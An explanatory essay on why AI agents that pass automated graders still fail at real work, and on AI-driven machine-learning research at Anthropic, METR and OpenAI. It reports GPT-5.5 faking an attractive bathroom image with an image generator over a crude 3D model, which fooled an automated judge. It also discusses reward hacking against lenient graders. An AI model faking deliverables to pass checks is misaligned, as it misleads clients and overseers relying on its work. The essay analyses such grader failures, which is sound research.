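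In a study published in March 2026, METR asked four maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a project, to review 296 patches that AI agents had written for SWE-bench Verified problems. METR estimated that the maintainers would reject about half of the patches that passed the tests. Some patches broke other code or failed to fix the fault, and others were badly written. The maintainers accepted only 68% of the original human patches when they reviewed them in the same way, and METR adjusted its estimate to account for this.

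The agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025 and, unlike human contributors, had no chance to revise their patches. METR therefore doesn't treat the result as a limit on what agents can do. But each patch had passed the kind of grader that developers use in training, so the study isolates what such graders miss. Karpathy guesses that training includes little reward for elegance, which would explain some of the rejections.

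Two studies from later in 2026 measured output instead of quality. In July, He and colleagues reported that the rate of pull requests (proposed changes that somebody else reviews) among 802 developers was 2.09 times the baseline. In September, Demirer, Musolff and Yang reported that AI had raised coding activity by up to 180% but releases of finished software by only 30%, and that downloads had not risen to match.

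This pattern would appear if AI sped up the coding and left the rest of the job as it was. Let *c* be the share of the effort behind a release that goes into coding, and let AI make coding *k* times as fast. Then

increase in releases = 1 / (1 − *c* + *c*/*k*)

With *k* = 2.8 and releases at 1.3 times their old level, *c* is about 0.36. On these assumptions, coding was a little over a third of the work, and even instant coding would raise releases to only about 1.56 times their old level. The estimate is rough because 180% is the top of the range and the extra activity may be code that nobody needs.

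### Why agents that pass tests fall short at work

Slow human review is a plausible explanation for the gap between code and releases, since reviewers must read twice as many pull requests, decide what belongs in the product and answer for the result. Review may delay the economic effects of good work, but it can't explain the results from Epoch AI or the Remote Labor Index, where people judged the agents' work directly and found it inadequate.

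Missing context about the workplace could explain the results of the first METR trial, where the developers knew things about their projects that weren't written down anywhere. It explains the freelance results much less well, because the agent gets the brief and every file it needs for those projects, and Fable 5 still failed on 84% of them.

Even when the context is written down, giving an agent access to it would solve only part of the problem, because the agent still has to find the relevant facts and combine them. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* describes AA-Briefcase, in which the facts for each project are scattered over thousands of files such as emails, chat threads and meeting transcripts. The top-scoring model, Fable 5, met all the criteria on only 3% of the 91 tasks. Weaker models overlooked the relevant files, while stronger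 ones met the obvious requirements but missed details they could work out only by combining several sources.

On the Remote Labor Index, agents' success rate wasn't lower on jobs that take humans longer, although *weak memory* should hurt most on long projects if it works as people usually suppose. Agents failed at some short jobs, such as transcribing music or playtesting a real-time game, and finished in minutes some digital art and coding jobs that would take a person hours. The Center for AI Safety concludes that METR's time horizon, which assumes that longer work is harder for AI, doesn't suit this mixture of jobs.

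The freelance projects don't test whether agents learn over many projects, which is different from remembering one long project. A benchmark built on the board game Earthborne Rangers does test learning from experience, and Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that its results suggest models have trouble with it. Dwarkesh Patel thinks most jobs depend on this ability. Lacking it could explain why an agent never becomes as useful as a colleague who has been there two years, but it hardly explains why an agent fails to match a new employee on the first day.

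*Missing environments* would explain why Epoch AI's models did better at coding and data analysis than at graphics and research design. Ho expects this pattern to continue. He finds writing an article easier than building the web page for the economic model, but he expects AI to master the web page first, partly because of the money involved. He puts the number of American software engineers at about 1.7 million, with median pay of $133,000, against 350,000 writing jobs at around $70,000. That makes about $226 billion a year in pay for software and $25 billion for writing, so developers have roughly nine times as much financial incentive to train for software.

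His other reason is that good writing is hard to measure, so agents would be weak in the same fields whether the cause was neglect or difficulty. Coding helps separate the two explanations because it has had both money and environments, and the maintainers in METR's study still rejected half the patches that passed the automated tests.

*Standards that no grader captures* account best for that result, and the Center for AI Safety found the same problem outside coding. Its researchers built an automated judge that opens each piece of freelance work in the proper software and decides whether a client would accept it. They set the judge's threshold so that it matched human evaluators on older models, then applied it to newer ones:

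| Model | Accepted by people | Accepted by the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Older models, used to set the threshold | 3.3% | About 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

The judge accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's work, while people accepted only 6.25%. Even if the judge accepted everything that people did, at least 65% of the work it accepted was work that people had rejected. For Opus 4.8, the share is at least 56%. In one project, GPT-5.5 had to design a bathroom and deliver pictures of the design. It used an image generator to fake an attractive picture, while its actual 3D model was crude and untextured. A judge can detect this only by opening and inspecting the 3D model, which takes the same software skills that the agents lack.

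The judge still ranked the models in nearly the right order, so it is useful for tracking progress. But if it were used to grade models during training, it would reward faked pictures.

Paying people to grade the attempts would avoid this. Suppose a person takes half an hour to judge one attempt and earns $50 an hour, and the model makes 64 attempts at each task. Grading then costs $1,600 a task, which is within the range that developers already pay for the tasks. Using three evaluators per attempt would raise the cost to $4,800, and using each task in five training runs would raise it to $24,000. These figures are illustrative assumptions, not reported prices. Human grading looks affordable for a few thousand valuable tasks but much too expensive for a million. Cheaper methods that sample human judgements could make it affordable for more tasks.

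### Experiments that would separate the explanations

Most of these field studies changed several things at once, or only measured the result. An employer and a developer working together could change one thing at a time, with the same kind of job throughout:

| Change | Result that would support the explanation |
|---|---|
| Train the model in environments for half of the job types it does badly, chosen at random | *Missing environments*: the chosen half improves quickly and the other half hardly at all |
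| Have an employee write a full briefing for each job | *Missing context*: the agent comes close to an employee's standard with no new training |
| Give the agent 20 similar jobs in a row and correct each one | *Weak memory*: a new employee soon stops repeating mistakes, while the agent keeps making them |
| Train one copy on automated grades and another on the decisions of people who use the work | *Uncaptured standards*: both do equally well by the automated grader, but people accept more of the second copy's work |
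| Double the number of reviewers | *Slow review*: more finished work reaches customers with the same agent |

The first and fourth experiments both involve building environments, but they test different investments. In the first, a developer extends the usual kind of grader to more types of work. In the fourth, the developer keeps the same tasks and pays for better grades. METR's study of maintainers suggests that better grades would now be the more worthwhile investment for coding, while a developer might need both investments for animation or architecture.

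The agent's other weaknesses can also hide the benefit of a single change. A full briefing helps little if the agent can't combine facts from different pages, which the stronger models failed to do on AA-Briefcase. Testing the briefing with and without additional training would show whether the two work better together. Human employees should do the same jobs under the same conditions, including the single attempt with no questions allowed, because the conditions may cause some of the gap.

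## Machine-learning research as a case of deliberate environment building

AI developers have strong reasons to train agents for machine-learning research, since it is their own work and automating it could speed up everything else they do. They also employ people who can tell a good experiment from a bad one. Barber and Denain write that developers build some environments themselves partly because of their expertise in AI research and partly to keep their training priorities secret. Kourabi and Patel write that all the labs are pursuing automated AI research, and that Google DeepMind's teams have been particularly interested in machine-learning environments. If agents are still weak at some part of this work, neglect by developers is a less likely explanation than it would be for a weakness in bookkeeping.

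Machine-learning research is also practical to train on because researchers do nearly all of it on computers. A developer can use researchers' real tools and code as the environment instead of building copies. But training takes a lot of computing time, because the agent often has to train a model to find out whether its idea worked.

### What the tasks look like

In one common kind of task, the agent gets a program that trains a small model and has to make it run faster. The grader runs the new version, checks that the results still pass a set of tests, and divides the old running time by the new one. If training took 60 minutes and now takes 20, the speed-up is 3x. The tests are needed because the easiest way for the agent to cut the running time is to train the model less.

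Running time gives GRPO more information than a pass or fail, since two attempts rarely get exactly the same score, but someone still has to decide how to convert the time into a score. Suppose four attempts reach speed-ups of 1x, 2x, 3x and 10x. If the score is the speed-up itself, the mean is 4 and the 3x attempt gets an advantage of −0.28, so training discourages it. If the score is the logarithm of the speed-up, the same attempt gets an advantage of +0.09, so training mildly encourages it.

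In other tasks, the agent has to reproduce a published paper or enter a data competition. In a competition, the agent builds a model from one set of data and submits predictions for another set whose answers it can't see. The grader measures the accuracy of the predictions and compares the result with a leaderboard of human entrants.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, list many public suites of such tasks, including these:

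| Suite | What the agent does | What the grader measures |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Solves seven research-engineering problems | Results compared with those of human experts under time limits |
| MLE-bench | Competes in 75 competitions from the site Kaggle | Each competition's own measure and its human leaderboard |
| CORE-Bench | Reruns published studies from their code and data | Whether the results match |
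| PostTrainBench | Gives small language models further training | Their scores on question-answering tests after a fixed time |
| NanoGPT speed run | Searches for faster ways to train a small language model | Training speed and the quality of the model |

OpenAI's PaperBench is more demanding than CORE-Bench. The agent itself has to write the code for a published paper, and a judging model grades the work against a rubric.

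Agents have already mastered some of these tasks. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the success rate on CORE-Bench rose from roughly 20% in 2024 to close to the maximum fifteen months later. Kirgis and colleagues cite a 2026 report from the company Prime Intellect that agents beat its human baseline on the NanoGPT speed run. Prime Intellect has also offered bounties for training environments based on speed runs. On PostTrainBench, GPT-5.5 kept stopping before its time ran out and testers had to tell it to continue, so its score reflects what it can do with human intervention.

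### Engineering with a stopwatch

Before releasing each new model, Anthropic gives it the same task of speeding up training code. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled human researcher needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

As Anthropic points out, the size of the speed-up depends on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves. Engineers have presumably removed most of the waste from code that costs millions of dollars to run, so these figures don't mean that Anthropic can train its commercial models 52 times as fast. The comparison between models is more informative because each one started from the same code. Mythos Preview's result was about 17 times that of Opus 4, eleven months later.

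The rise fits the prediction that ability improves fastest on tasks that can be scored quickly, but it doesn't show that environments for machine-learning research caused the improvement. Anthropic doesn't say whether Claude was trained on similar tasks, and general training in programming may have been enough to produce the rise.

Claude also does well at engineering problems that arrive without a specification. When a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, an engineer gave Claude access to the computers and a little text about the incident. Claude changed one setting at a time until it found the debugging option responsible, and confirmed a fix in about two hours. Anthropic estimates that the same work would take a person two to three days. It classes such problems as open-ended and reports that Claude's success rate on them reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage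 points in six months, with another copy of Claude judging which sessions had succeeded. In the upgrade case, only the method was open-ended, since everyone could see whether the jobs had stopped crashing.

### Longer work, by the developers' own count

In September 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. Raj explains in *AI is now building AI* that the figure is based on a scale devised by Epoch AI. At level 3, the AI does large pieces of work under close human direction. At level 4, called "leads", it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. At level 5, it works with no human involvement. More than 90% of the work had reached level 3 or higher, and none had reached level 5.

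According to a report on the Chinese technology site IT之家, *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal work records, chat messages and other documents for July and sorted them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude then investigated how much AI contributed to each kind of task, and a separate copy assigned the level of contribution. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of having AI assess AI-generated work and the lack of a standard method.

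The number of tasks above a threshold can also jump when ability grows steadily. If a quarter of the work was just below level 4 in February, a modest improvement could have raised most of it to level 4 by August.

OpenAI made a similar claim the same month. In its post *Research acceleration*, it announced that by its own measurements it had built an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct the system and set the research priorities. Help Net Security reported that more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours needed human intervention. OpenAI aims to have a fully fledged automated researcher by March 2028.

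Employees' estimates of how much AI helps them are even harder to interpret. In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 people on its research teams, and the median respondent said Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they could without AI. Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives a low-confidence guess of about 1.55 times for the work overall and 1.75 times for research engineering. METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its sample size, framing and coarse questions. By October the figure in informal polls had risen to about 12 times, which METR treated as very weak evidence.

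METR has also provided the best outside check on this work. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), its researchers studied Anthropic's internal data and interviewed staff over 11 weeks. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports the main result that, since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models on the company's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index have grown 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds that METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, with great uncertainty, and that staff still used AI mostly as an assistant.

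Outsiders can't fully check this assessment either, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the details could help other developers go faster. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports the finding that Anthropic's own public risk report from August had understated the acceleration.

The result can be consistent with the steady pace of the public Epoch index because the two measure different things. METR included models that Anthropic hadn't released, and a company that started from behind can speed up while the record across all companies advances at the same pace.

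METR's estimate covers well-specified tasks. According to Infobae, METR warned that an index of easily verified tasks may exaggerate the real improvement. Agents could therefore be speeding up the kind of progress that the index can detect. METR also saw no sign of a major bottleneck in algorithms, computing or data over the next 12 months, though it had little confidence in that conclusion. If "data" includes training environments, the conclusion is some evidence against the strong claim, at least for a company that can use its own models to help build environments.

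### Judgement without a stopwatch

No program can grade a choice of research question, so Kirgis and colleagues asked people who had already spent months on the same question to grade the agents' work. They used two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but had not yet made public. They gave an agent each paper's central question and had at least one of the paper's authors review the result as if for the conference. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how well developers can control them. The other was how to detect when the data given to a model built for tables has changed in character.

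Each agent ran Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use, graphics processors for experiments and full web access. The agents did the engineering with almost no help. They read the literature, repaired crashing machines, ran hundreds of experiments and typeset their papers. Most of the collaborators Kirgis and colleagues surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix.

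The reviewers rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. They thought the agents' first ideas were reasonable and close to their own early approaches. The agents went wrong once those ideas ran into difficulty. One had planned to spend at least 36 hours comparing three methods, but it tried one, liked the early results and stopped exploring after five hours. The other ruled out six approaches within 14 hours, using small or artificial tests. With about 110 hours left, it decided to argue that the kind of detector it had failed to build couldn't exist. Both agents left more than half of their model budget unspent.

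Kirgis and colleagues repeated the second question with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own harness. That agent found a real dataset, whereas the first had relied mostly on artificial changes, but it also ran experiments too small to support its conclusions. It spent its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out ideas, which left little for testing the best one properly.

Two questions are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own way of answering. Some of the team disclose that they were already known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. The original authors also had far more time, but that is a less convincing explanation for the agents' results because the agents didn't use all the time they had. Both models are older than GPT-6 Astra, so the results may not hold for current agents.

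The agents had access to automated reviewers throughout, which found many of the faults that the human reviewers later found. A copy of the model that saw only the finished paper never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims rather than starting again with a better idea. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that models may be better at judging research than at doing it, in which case a developer could use a model as a grader and train on its verdicts.

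That would be a way to build environments for judgement, but the experiment doesn't show that the grader would work. Both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well. The agents' own reviewer mostly gave a "weak reject" to papers that the experts rejected outright, and another automated reviewer recommended accepting early drafts. Training agents against such lenient reviewers would encourage reward hacking.

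The attempts would be expensive even with a perfect judge. At $3,000 each, a group of 64 attempts at one research question would cost $192,000 in model use, 400 times what Erdil and colleagues estimated for a group of long software attempts. An expert marker would need days per paper. In expense and marking time, open-ended machine-learning research is closer to laboratory biology than to fixing bugs.

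Developers could first build environments for smaller decisions, and Anthropic has a test that resembles one. Anthropic took 129 moments from real research sessions where a researcher had taken an unhelpful direction, showed a model only the work up to that point, and asked what to do next. A judging model that had been shown how the session ended compared the model's suggestion with the researcher's choice. It rated Claude Opus 4.5's suggestion better in 51% of comparisons and Mythos Preview's in 64%.

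Anthropic picked those moments because the researcher had chosen badly. On another 127 moments, where the researcher's next move was already strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. If the two kinds of moment were equally common (an assumption made for illustration), a model that won 64% of the time on the first kind and 20% on the second would win 42% of the time overall. The judge also had information only about what followed the researcher's choice, and could only estimate what the alternative would have led to. The gain from 51% to 64% still suggests that models are getting better at choosing the next step, and a large company has many such sessions to learn from.

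### A safety problem with a score

Agents did much better on a research problem that had a numerical score to improve. In April 2026 Anthropic published a project in which a team of Claude agents studied whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The question matters for safety because people may one day have to supervise systems more capable than themselves. OpenAI's researchers had used chess puzzles to study it in 2023.

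The score is the share of a gap that a method recovers:

gap recovered = (result − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The floor is how well the weak supervisor does alone, and the ceiling is how well the strong model does when trained on correct answers. If the floor were 60% and the ceiling 80% (invented figures), a method that brought the strong model to 70% would recover half the gap.

Two human researchers recovered about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. The agents recovered 97%, proposing hypotheses, running every experiment and sharing their findings with one another. They worked for 800 hours in total and used about $18,000 of computing. If each researcher worked 40 hours, the agents had ten times as many hours as the two researchers combined, so the comparison is better evidence of what a developer can get for $18,000 than of which side had better ideas.

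People chose the problem and wrote the scoring method. The agents scored high on a small version of the problem, but their result didn't transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells.

The score may explain why the safety project succeeded while the two papers were rejected. With a score, agents can tell whether each idea has failed and by how much, which the agents in Kirgis and colleagues' experiment had to judge for themselves. But the safety project also had six times the budget and several agents working in parallel, and its question may have been easier. A fair test would give the same agents the same problem with and without the score.

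### Which abilities to bring forward

If the choice of training environments decides which abilities agents gain first, developers could use it to make agents good at safety research before they become equally good at making models more powerful. Developers could turn more safety problems into scored tasks and train agents on them. Finding deliberately planted faults in a model would suit this well, because whoever planted the faults already knows the correct answers.

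Anthropic deliberately limited Fable 5's abilities in frontier AI research, so Kirgis and colleagues couldn't test it. Withholding an existing ability is easier than creating a missing one, but this example shows that a developer may decide which research skills its customers get.

Critics can reply that agents will lag at work that is hard to grade, whatever environments developers choose to build. A grader can check whether an agent found a planted fault, but not whether a model would behave well in a situation nobody has thought to stage, and some of the most important safety questions are about such situations. Capabilities research, by contrast, has many ready-made scores, such as running time and benchmark results.

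Agents that speed up only gradable work could leave safety research behind even if a developer treats both fields alike. In an invented example, agents make the gradable part of any project ten times as fast and leave the rest unchanged, and 80% of a typical capabilities project is gradable but only 40% of a safety project is. The capabilities project then goes 1/(0.2 + 0.08) ≈ 3.6 times as fast, and the safety project 1/(0.6 + 0.04) ≈ 1.6 times. If researchers found good graders for half of the remaining safety work, the gradable share would rise to 70% and the safety project would go 2.7 times as fast, which is still a smaller speedup than the capabilities project gets.

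Transfer further complicates the choice of environments, because an agent that learns to debug training runs can do so for a safety team or for a team building a stronger model. Environments for general engineering therefore speed up both safety and capabilities research. Only environments for skills that safety research uses and capabilities research doesn't would do much to change which advances first, and those skills probably have the fewest graders.

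Anthropic doubts that weak judgement will hold agents back for long. It argues that most progress in AI comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, and that models may eventually acquire research taste, just as they learned to explain jokes. It also concedes that nobody knows whether today's training methods can produce research taste. Kirgis and colleagues accept part of this argument, since they don't know how much of frontier development depends on open-ended research. If measurable engineering is enough to keep capabilities improving, weak judgement would hurt safety research more than capabilities research.

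Public data doesn't yet show whether agents are speeding up capabilities research more than safety research. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) warn in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that capability benchmarks may not capture this difference. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, also finds in *When AI Builds AI* that the existing evidence is insufficient and depends almost entirely on what companies volunteer.

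Anthropic reported that in a sample week in July 2026, safety work used about 6% of the company's computing for AI research and development, and about 12% of the portion used for AI-driven work. Safety's share was therefore about twice as large in AI-driven work as in the company's research and development overall. Business Today reports that the company considers the figures conservative and computing an imperfect measure, because some safety research depends more on human expertise.
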